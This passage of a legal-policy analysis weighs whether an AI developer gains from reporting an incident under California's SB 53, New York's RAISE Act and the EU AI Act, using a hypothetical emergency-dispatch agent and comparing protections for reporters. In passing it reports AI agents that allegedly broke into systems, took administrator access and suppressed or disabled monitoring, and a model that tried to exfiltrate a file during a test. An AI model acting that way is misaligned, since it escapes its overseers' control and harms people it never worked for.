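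A developer that warns the organizations its agents broke into also cannot realistically keep the incident from the authorities, because any of those organizations can pass on the warning. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the company has notified affected organizations since the Hugging Face attack.

Other incidents have no outside victim. The complaint, whose claims no court has tested, also alleges that experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access. Outsiders could hardly have noticed that. For such events, *p* depends almost entirely on the company's staff and on what the company chooses to publish.

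Larkfield is somewhere in between. The callers and the ambulance services know that the ambulances came late, but not that the monitor was off. The chance that officials learn of the incident can therefore be much higher than the chance that they learn of the underlying violation, say 0.6 against 0.2. In the state illustration, silence then costs $600,000 for the missing report and $200,000 for the monitor, more than the $500,000 for reporting. In the EU illustration, silence costs €30 million for the missing report and €40 million for the monitor, well below the €120 million for reporting. The answers differ because the EU provider has much more to lose from the underlying violation.

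They also make a third option attractive, a state report that describes the closed calls but leaves out the monitor. If the omission cut *q* from 0.5 to 0.2, the report would cost $200,000 on average, less than a full report and less than silence whenever *p* exceeds 0.1. Based on the penalties alone, Larkfield would then file the partial report, unless it thought the omission was likely to count as a violation too.

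#### Employees

Marta and Owen, the engineers, both know about the monitor. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, and SB 53 adds to the breaches they can report. According to LawAI, these now include a frontier developer's failure to report an incident and a large frontier developer's failure to follow its framework. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a breach, so Owen is protected even if a court later decides that the incident wasn't reportable.

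Larkfield's silence therefore gives its staff something new to report. Before the 15 days are up, Owen could tell the attorney general only that Larkfield had broken its framework, but afterwards he could also say that it had failed to report the incident.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives some extra rights to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. If Larkfield punishes one of them, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. Larkfield must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for other, legitimate reasons. A successful employee can recover attorney's fees, and a judge deciding whether to order temporary relief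 must consider the chilling effect on colleagues.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the complaints and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director the complaint accuses. If Owen uses the channel in late March, Larkfield's directors will hear about the missing monitor by the summer, and a director who then does nothing will find it hard to claim ignorance.

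The protection has gaps. The danger from Larkfield's agent would probably be too small to count as a catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that California's whistleblower law covers only people with employment contracts under California law and caps the fine for retaliation at $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act has no whistleblower provisions of its own. But LawAI describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers that don't involve a breach of the law.

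The number of people who know about the incident matters as much as their legal protection. Suppose each has a 2% chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance that at least one tells |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 15 | 26% |
| 33 | 49% |
| 50 | 64% |

With fifteen people, the chance that at least one speaks is just above the state threshold, and with thirty-three it is just above the EU threshold. This assumes that each person decides independently, which is doubtful because colleagues can persuade each other to speak or stay silent. Still, an investigation like Owen's usually involves engineers, managers and lawyers, and a large developer would struggle to keep the group below fifteen.

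#### The public

Anyone can use California's reporting channel, including the injured caller or a dispatcher who saw the agent close her call. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so a dispatcher's message could go unread. A developer's report is more likely to lead to action, which lowers *p* relative to *q*.

Outsiders can also compare a company's conduct with its published promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This remains an allegation. Outsiders can easily notice a missing document but not a monitor that somebody switched off inside the company, so two breaches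 of the same framework can have very different values of *p*.

#### Outside evaluators

Companies that evaluate models for developers see much of what employees see, but SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation. The legislature dropped contractors from the whistleblower provisions before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly. The act forbids contracts that stop the responsible employees from speaking to the attorney general, but has no similar rule for evaluators' contracts. An evaluator who depends on Larkfield for work and has signed a confidentiality agreement will probably take a problem to Larkfield first and may not report it to anyone else.

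A tester with no such ties can speak freely. According to The Vanguard USA, Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Developers of models that anyone can download and test have less control over what outsiders discover.

#### Other incidents

The discovery of one incident can expose others. For example, OpenAI admitted to at least 80 losses of control while the state was investigating it over the Hugging Face attack.

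Suppose a company hides ten incidents, each with a 5% chance of coming to light by itself. The chance that at least one does is 40%. If investigators then find the rest, *p* for each incident rises from 5% to 40%, above the state threshold. A company that decides whether to report each incident separately will underestimate its risk.

Time has the same effect. A 13% chance of discovery each year becomes about a 50% chance over the five years the AI Office has to impose a fine. That is just above the EU threshold without credit.

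### What the calculation leaves out

#### Lawsuits

For a company of Larkfield's size, the Sacramento caller's claim could easily cost more than California's penalties. Suppose she would receive $10 million in damages if she won, and her chance of winning is 70% if her lawyers know about the monitor and 40% if they don't. Assume that if Larkfield reports, her lawyers obtain the report and learn about the monitor. Larkfield's expected cost is then $7.5 million, made up of $500,000 in penalties and $7 million in damages. If it stays silent, its expected cost is $4 million if nobody finds out and $9 million if officials do. Reporting is cheaper only if *p* exceeds 0.7, compared with 0.25 without the lawsuit.

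The result depends on whether silence hides the monitor from her lawyers. If they would learn of it from Larkfield's logs once she sued, the damages are the same whether or not Larkfield reports, and the threshold returns to 0.25. Silence protects Larkfield from her claim mainly if she never suspects the agent and so never sues.

#### Orders and publicity

A state can ask for more than a penalty. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from conduct he considers risky. The case also provides the closest thing to evidence about *q*. His complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in early October, only weeks before the lawsuit, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The case does not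 give a value for *q* under SB 53, because the disclosure was a public statement rather than a filed incident report and the state sued under general laws.

Disclosure also helped OpenAI, which cited its published technical and independent reports in its reply to the lawsuit. A company that had published nothing would have had less to cite in its defense.

#### Staff

Marta and Owen will notice if Larkfield conceals the incident. Engineers who see a company hide an incident have less reason to bring the next problem to their managers and more reason to take it to the attorney general, so silence raises *p* for later incidents. Silence also makes those incidents more likely, since managers can't fix faults they don't hear about. The people who decide to stay silent may also face personal risks that the company's calculation leaves out, as the conviction of Uber's security chief showed.

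#### Warnings to others

If Larkfield reports, another developer may check its own monitor and prevent an injury. Larkfield pays for the report and gets none of that benefit, so a company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will report less often than the public would want. Kaplow and Shavell leave this benefit out of their main analysis but mention it in a footnote, with the example of a toxic spill whose effects are easier to limit if the authorities hear of it early. The benefit is a reason to make reporting cheaper than their formula requires, at least where an early warning could prevent further harm, even if that weakens deterrence somewhat.

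#### Penalties that are small beside revenue

For a company at the $500 million revenue minimum for a large frontier developer, *U* and *N* together are 0.4% of a year's revenue. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the difference between reporting and silence is $300,000, which Larkfield could spend on lawyers while deciding. The state penalties are therefore unlikely to decide whether it reports, and the caller's lawsuit, the staff or the press will matter more. In the EU illustration, the same chance of discovery gives a difference of €95 million in favor of silence, which is large enough to matter to a board.

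## Proposals to protect reporters and the evidence for them

A legislator who wants an honest report from a company in that position can choose among four existing rules, mostly found outside AI law.

| Rule | What officials could do with Larkfield's sentence about the monitor | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leave reports usable | Quote it to prove the lapse | California's and New York's AI laws |
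| Promise mitigation credit | Quote it, then ask for a smaller penalty | US environmental enforcement |
| Bar use of the report | Prove the lapse with other evidence | US cyber incident law, German data protection law |
| Bar derivative use too | Nothing, unless they have an independent source | US aviation safety reports |

The best choice depends on what the reports are for, which researchers have not agreed on. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the purpose of incident reports among the field's open questions. The AI laws pursue both learning and accountability. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and rail, and found that few reporting systems pursue both goals, because they "often point toward opposing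 design choices".

### Leaving reports usable

People who favor this rule want reports because officials can act on them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators can't enforce rules against dangers they don't know about, and that reporting duties "proactively keep regulators in the loop". On this view, an attorney general who learns about the monitor from Larkfield's report is using the report as intended.

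Data breach laws provide some evidence that reporting to an enforcer can improve conduct. Some US states require companies to report breaches to the attorney general. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that this duty reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Kesari measured harm to consumers, so his results don't show how many breaches companies still hid.

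*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that careful companies don't need protection, because documentation and transparency reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. That is plausible for a developer whose records show that its monitor was running, but it doesn't help Larkfield, whose records show that its monitor wasn't.

Victims have the most to lose from the alternatives. The caller in Sacramento never agreed to help the industry learn. If the law kept Larkfield's report out of court, she could learn about the seventeen days only from logs that her lawyers might not know to request. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have already used protective orders and confidential settlements to hide product defects from the public. Making incident reports secret in court would give companies another way to do this. The public also loses if a company can avoid a penalty by filing a report,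 because the company then has less reason to keep the monitor on.

The rules for American accident investigations offer a partial compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot punish anyone. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of damages suits but lets victims use its factual reports. Under a similar rule for AI, the caller could use Larkfield's report to prove that the monitor was off, but could not show the jury Larkfield's analysis of why nobody noticed.

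### Promising a smaller penalty

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conditional safe harbor that could reduce penalties or grant immunity for companies that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them. It would exclude "certain serious or bad-faith cases". *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which focuses on India, also recommends liability protections for good-faith reporting and compliance benefits for companies that actively manage risks.

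The US Environmental Protection Agency has run such a scheme since 1995. It waives the punitive part of a civil penalty if a company meets nine conditions, including disclosing the violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correcting it within 60. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction. The agency can still recover whatever money the company saved by breaking the law. A fixed reduction of this size would change most of the results in the calculation comparing reporting with silence, unlike the 20% British Airways received.

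If Larkfield had found the missing monitor in an internal audit on 10 March and disclosed it by the end of the month, a similar policy could have spared it the punitive penalty. After 20 March it would get no relief, because the agency excludes violations that caused serious actual harm. It also excludes violations found through legally required monitoring. A law with the same exclusions would encourage companies to look for lapses before anyone is hurt, but it would hardly affect the reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, since most of those concern injuries.

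### Barring use of the report

Wei and Heim write that companies and individuals commonly cite fear of liability as a main reason not to report. They add that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect their reports to appear in litigation. This is perhaps the best argument for protection, because it concerns enforcement as well as learning from incidents. An attorney general who can quote every report may find that the logs and emails he needs do not exist.

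*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes another fear, that reporting an incident will give a company a reputation for building unsafe agents. It suggests that confidential systems like aviation's could make companies less hesitant to report. California and New York already keep reports confidential, so any further gain there would have to come from limiting what officials and courts can do with the reports.

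Legislators can provide part of this protection by choosing who receives the reports. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST sets technical standards and does not regulate, which ARI expects to increase reporters' confidence. Wei and Heim likewise found that reporters may have more trust in agencies that cannot punish them. They also note that regulators sometimes have a reason not to ask for reports, because a long list of incidents may make them look bad. California's Office of Emergency Services is a similar recipient, but its power to pass reports on weakens reporters' confidence, as it would for NIST if NIST could forward every report to an attorney general.

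### Barring derivative use as well

American aviation goes furthest in protecting reporters, and writers on AI incidents often cite it as a model. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. They told their airline, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system and soon handed it to NASA, which does not regulate pilots.

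NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA's rules bar the agency from using a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement, except where the information concerns accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days usually avoids the penalty. Pilots therefore have a reason to report even if a controller saw what they did. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a pending AI bill, praises this arrangement because "no one tries to keep things secret out of fear".

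The wording is easy to copy. A bill on reports of unexplained objects in American airspace, reproduced by congress.wiki, would bar the head of the FAA from using these reports "(or information derived therefrom)" in enforcement, with the same exception for "accidents or criminal offenses".

That exception would remove Larkfield's protection, because two people were permanently injured. Aviation gives full protection to near misses, and Wei and Heim found a consensus that people should be able to report near misses without punishment, since nobody was harmed. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Most of what people can learn from a reporting system comes from those harmless incidents. California and New York require reports of very few harmless events, so a legislator who wants aviation's results would have to collect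 reports of near misses too, and could protect those reports with little harm to victims. A protected report of Larkfield's near misses in January might have exposed the problem two months before the injuries.

EU aviation law also protects some mandatory reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, proposes Regulation 376/2014 as a model for Article 73 of the AI Act. The regulation requires officials to remove identifying details and follows "just culture", the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Member states must not start proceedings over unintentional infringements that they know of only because of a report, though their criminal law still applies.

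Much of this protection is for employees, and a legislator could copy that part without protecting Larkfield. If the law stopped Larkfield from punishing Marta for forgetting to switch the monitor back on, she could tell her manager as soon as she noticed. The injured callers and the attorney general could still pursue their cases against the company. Whistleblower laws don't provide this protection because they cover people who report a violation, not people who admit their own mistake.

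### Three clauses a legislator could copy

#### NIS2: notifying does not increase liability

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires operators of important services to notify authorities of significant incidents. Article 23(1) reads, "The mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability" (copy at Springlex, 2022). The EU put a nearly identical sentence in its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected products, but left it out of the AI Act.

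In an AI law, this clause would stop an official or judge from treating Larkfield's decision to report as proof of fault. That would make it stronger than the code of practice's non-admission clause, and it would fill a gap in both state laws. But the clause covers only the "mere act" of notifying. Larkfield could still be liable for leaving the monitor off, and the AI Office could still quote the report.

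NIS2 also covers voluntary reports. According to Springlex, a voluntary notification must not create obligations the company would otherwise have avoided, though this does not restrict criminal investigations. A similar rule could help a developer that reports an event outside the legal definitions.

#### The US cyber incident act: limits on enforcers and courts

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Act's protections, published in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, include a confidentiality rule and restrictions on two kinds of use.

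Federal, state and local governments may not use information about an incident "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate the company, including through enforcement. The report, and documents created "for the sole purpose" of preparing it, also may not be received in evidence, obtained in discovery or otherwise used in proceedings before any federal, state or local court or authority.

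If SB 53 had these clauses, California's attorney general could not build a case against Larkfield on facts he knew only from the report, and the injured caller could neither obtain the report nor read it to a jury. The company's logs, emails and ordinary post-incident analysis would stay available, because the act preserves discovery of records that had another purpose. Owen's chronology would be unprotected if the engineers also needed it to repair the agent.

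It is less clear whether the attorney general could read the report and then subpoena the logs. Larkfield would argue that he was using the report in an enforcement action. The attorney general would reply that the act creates no defense to discovery of other records. Because of the word "solely", a complaint from an ambulance service could also let him use the same facts.

The act has three further limits that a legislator should notice before copying it:

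- A government that lets companies meet its own reporting duty by reporting to CISA may use the information. California and New York may both accept federal reports in place of their own, so a federal AI law with this exception might not protect Larkfield from them.
- Federal officials may use reports to investigate and prosecute offenses arising out of the incident. The obvious targets are hackers, but the wording does not exclude the company's own staff.
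- The immunity from lawsuits covers only suits "solely based on" the submission of the report. The caller's claim is about her injury, so she could still sue.

The way the act treats follow-up questions is also worth copying. According to govinfo, answers to CISA's first request for information get the same protection as a report. If a company ignores the request and CISA has to issue a subpoena, the company loses that protection, and the agency may pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors who can act on them.

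Nobody knows yet how judges will interpret these clauses. The reporting duty begins only with an implementing rule, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it.

An older US law has a similar clause, but the word "lawful" weakens it. The law bars state and local governments, with some exceptions, from using shared information about cyber threats to regulate a company's "lawful activity", according to govinfo. Larkfield could hardly rely on this clause, because the attorney general would be alleging that leaving the monitor off was unlawful.

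#### The German consent rule

Under section 43(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a company's notification of a personal-data breach may be used against the person required to make it in proceedings over administrative fines "only with the consent" of that person (activeMind.legal translation). A parallel clause covers criminal proceedings.

If the AI Act had such a clause, the AI Office could not cite Larkfield's report in a fining decision without Larkfield's consent. Larkfield might consent, because the AI Act requires officials to consider whether a company reported its own infringement, and Larkfield would find it hard to claim credit for a report it had kept out of the case. A company can still be fined under such a clause, as Knuddels was in 2018.

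The clause does not mention civil courts, so the caller in Ghent could still use the report in a claim for damages. It is also unclear whether the clause bars derivative use. A similar rule in German insolvency law uses the same verb, *verwenden* (to use), which the legislature chose to stop prosecutors from treating a debtor's answers as leads. A company could argue that the data protection rule is equally broad. Some German commentators doubt that a member state may limit fines under an EU regulation this way.

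| Use of Larkfield's report | NIS2 clause | US cyber clause | German clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| As proof in a fining case | Allowed | Barred | Barred without consent |
| As a lead to the logs | Allowed | Disputable | Disputable |
| By an injured caller in court | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| In a criminal trial | Allowed | Barred as evidence, allowed for investigation | Barred without consent |

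Each clause binds only the authorities and courts of its own legal system. A German-style clause in the AI Act, for example, would not stop a lawyer in California from demanding the European report. US legislators could bar US courts from admitting foreign incident reports, but the 2022 act covers only reports to CISA.

In an incident like Larkfield's, the injured caller's claim could cost the company far more than the state penalties, so a clause that restrains only the attorney general would do little to encourage a report. A clause that also restrains the caller would encourage it more, but would leave her worse off.

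### Does protection bring more reports?

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports. Parliament then made reports confidential and gave immunity to staff who reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage or negligence due to drugs or alcohol. *Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by an international aviation safety network, describes how the change affected Denmark's air traffic control provider.

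| | Year before | First year after |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 15 | 980 |
| Reports of aircraft coming too close together | About 15 | 40 to 50 |

Most of the new reports were about smaller problems, but reports of the most dangerous events roughly tripled. Flying is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so controllers had probably been leaving many such events unreported. Immunity and confidentiality were introduced together, so the figures can't show the effect of each one separately. There was also no comparison group.

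Denmark applied the same idea to hospitals in 2004. Its Act on Patient Safety obliged health staff to report adverse events and barred employers, the supervisory authority and the courts from punishing them because of a report. Staff filed 5,740 reports in the first twelve months (Lundgaard et al., 2005). Denmark had no national system before, so nobody can calculate an increase. The act protects individual staff and bars only sanctions that result from the report, so officials can still act on a patient's complaint. Danish patients can also claim compensation from a public scheme without proving negligence, so protecting reports harms them less than it would harm Larkfield's callers, who have to prove their case.

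Wei and Heim report that American aviation staff have filed more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also ran a copy of the system for the railroads and promised confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it did not work, so protection alone was clearly not enough. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success partly to involving its future users early. They also note that labor unions help run some of the FAA's other programs, but AI developers have almost no unions.

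In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Physicians who say this may not follow through, however, and people can remain afraid to report even with formal protection. Wei and Heim cite the same study for the finding that people worried about being identified even in anonymous systems.

### Does it weaken enforcement?

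The best evidence about companies comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's penalty reductions. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel compared facilities that disclosed violations with others that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Immunity and the threat of punishment therefore both encouraged disclosure, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts.

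In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed themselves with those the EPA found. The self-disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. A regulator that only counted disclosures would have overestimated the program's success.

Using data on hazardous waste, Stafford (2007) found that facilities that disclosed violations faced fewer inspections afterwards, and that facilities with poor records gained the most. A company could therefore disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a serious one. Toffel and Short (2011) also found that regulators shifted inspections away from companies that disclosed violations, but those companies then complied better and polluted less, so the reduced scrutiny seemed justified.

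These studies compare facilities that chose to report their own violations with facilities that did not, and well-run companies may be more willing to report. The studies suggest that leniency need not ruin enforcement if inspections continue, but that legislators should not expect it to bring out the worst violations. The program did not cover cases with serious injuries, like Larkfield's.

### A handful of companies

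Aviation and hospital reports come mostly from individuals worried about their jobs, while Larkfield's report comes from lawyers who will compare penalties, damages and publicity. The environmental studies are a closer comparison, but they cover thousands of facilities that inspectors visit repeatedly. A company that trains frontier models may have one reportable incident in several years and may never have met an inspector.

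Removing names also works poorly in a small industry. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that rare combinations of categories can identify the parties to an incident. If a public summary mentions an AI agent for ambulance services that closed emergency calls, people in the industry will know that Larkfield made it.

It would also be very hard to tell whether protection had worked. If developers file an average of four reports a year, chance alone will produce six or more in about one year out of five. To have a 50% chance of detecting a real rise in the average from four to six, researchers would need about ten years of reports from before the new law and ten years from after it. By then the models and the companies would have changed a great deal.

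AI developers may also keep quiet for reasons other than fear of punishment. Wei and Heim mention competition and reluctance to share data about models, and doubt that aviation's voluntary system would suit the industry. A close partnership between officials and a few rich companies could also lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator starts to serve the companies, and immunity would give those companies something valuable to lobby for.

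But an advantage of a small industry is that legislators can require every company to take part. *House members introduce rail safety bill* (2026) describes an American bill that would make Amtrak and all Class I railroads, the largest freight companies, join the confidential system that most railroads ignored. Mandatory participation would make it easier to answer Sidhu and colleagues' question about what to collect beyond serious incidents. The law could require developers to report both serious harm and near misses, but protect them only when they report near misses.

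### Pending changes

No pending AI bill or rule appears to bar officials or courts from using an AI developer's incident report against the developer. The most important American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

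PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, describes a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents to an under secretary of commerce. It does not mention a limit on enforcement. It describes a federal Freedom of Information Act exemption for assessment reports, but not expressly for incident reports. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If those penalties applied to a developer's failure to follow its own framework, Larkfield could owe up to $17 million for its seventeen days.

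According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would require developers to report within 72 hours if they lost control of a model or somebody gained unauthorized access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify. Developers would therefore have to report many harmless events, which aviation treats most leniently, but would get no leniency for doing so.

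The commentary also points out that the reports would contain little and that the under secretary could not issue subpoenas. Larkfield might benefit, because an official who read its report could not demand the logs. But this protection would be unintended, and weak because the government could still seek documents in a lawsuit. The commentary favors aviation's system, in which one office collects confidential reports and a separate board with subpoena power investigates accidents.

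The bill would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. According to the commentary, the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. According to PRIA, states could still enforce general laws that do not single out developers. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, as would the Sacramento caller's negligence claim, so the federal report could become evidence in both.

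Some protection would not need a new statute. The environmental agency adopted its penalty reductions as its own policy, and an attorney general could likewise announce that a developer who reports on time and in full will pay a fixed fraction of the usual penalty. New York's AI office could not promise this on the attorney general's behalf. In the EU, the Commission could use its final guidance on Article 73, which it has not yet published, to explain how much a prompt, complete report would reduce a fine set by the AI Office. The September 2025 draft gives no figure for this reduction.
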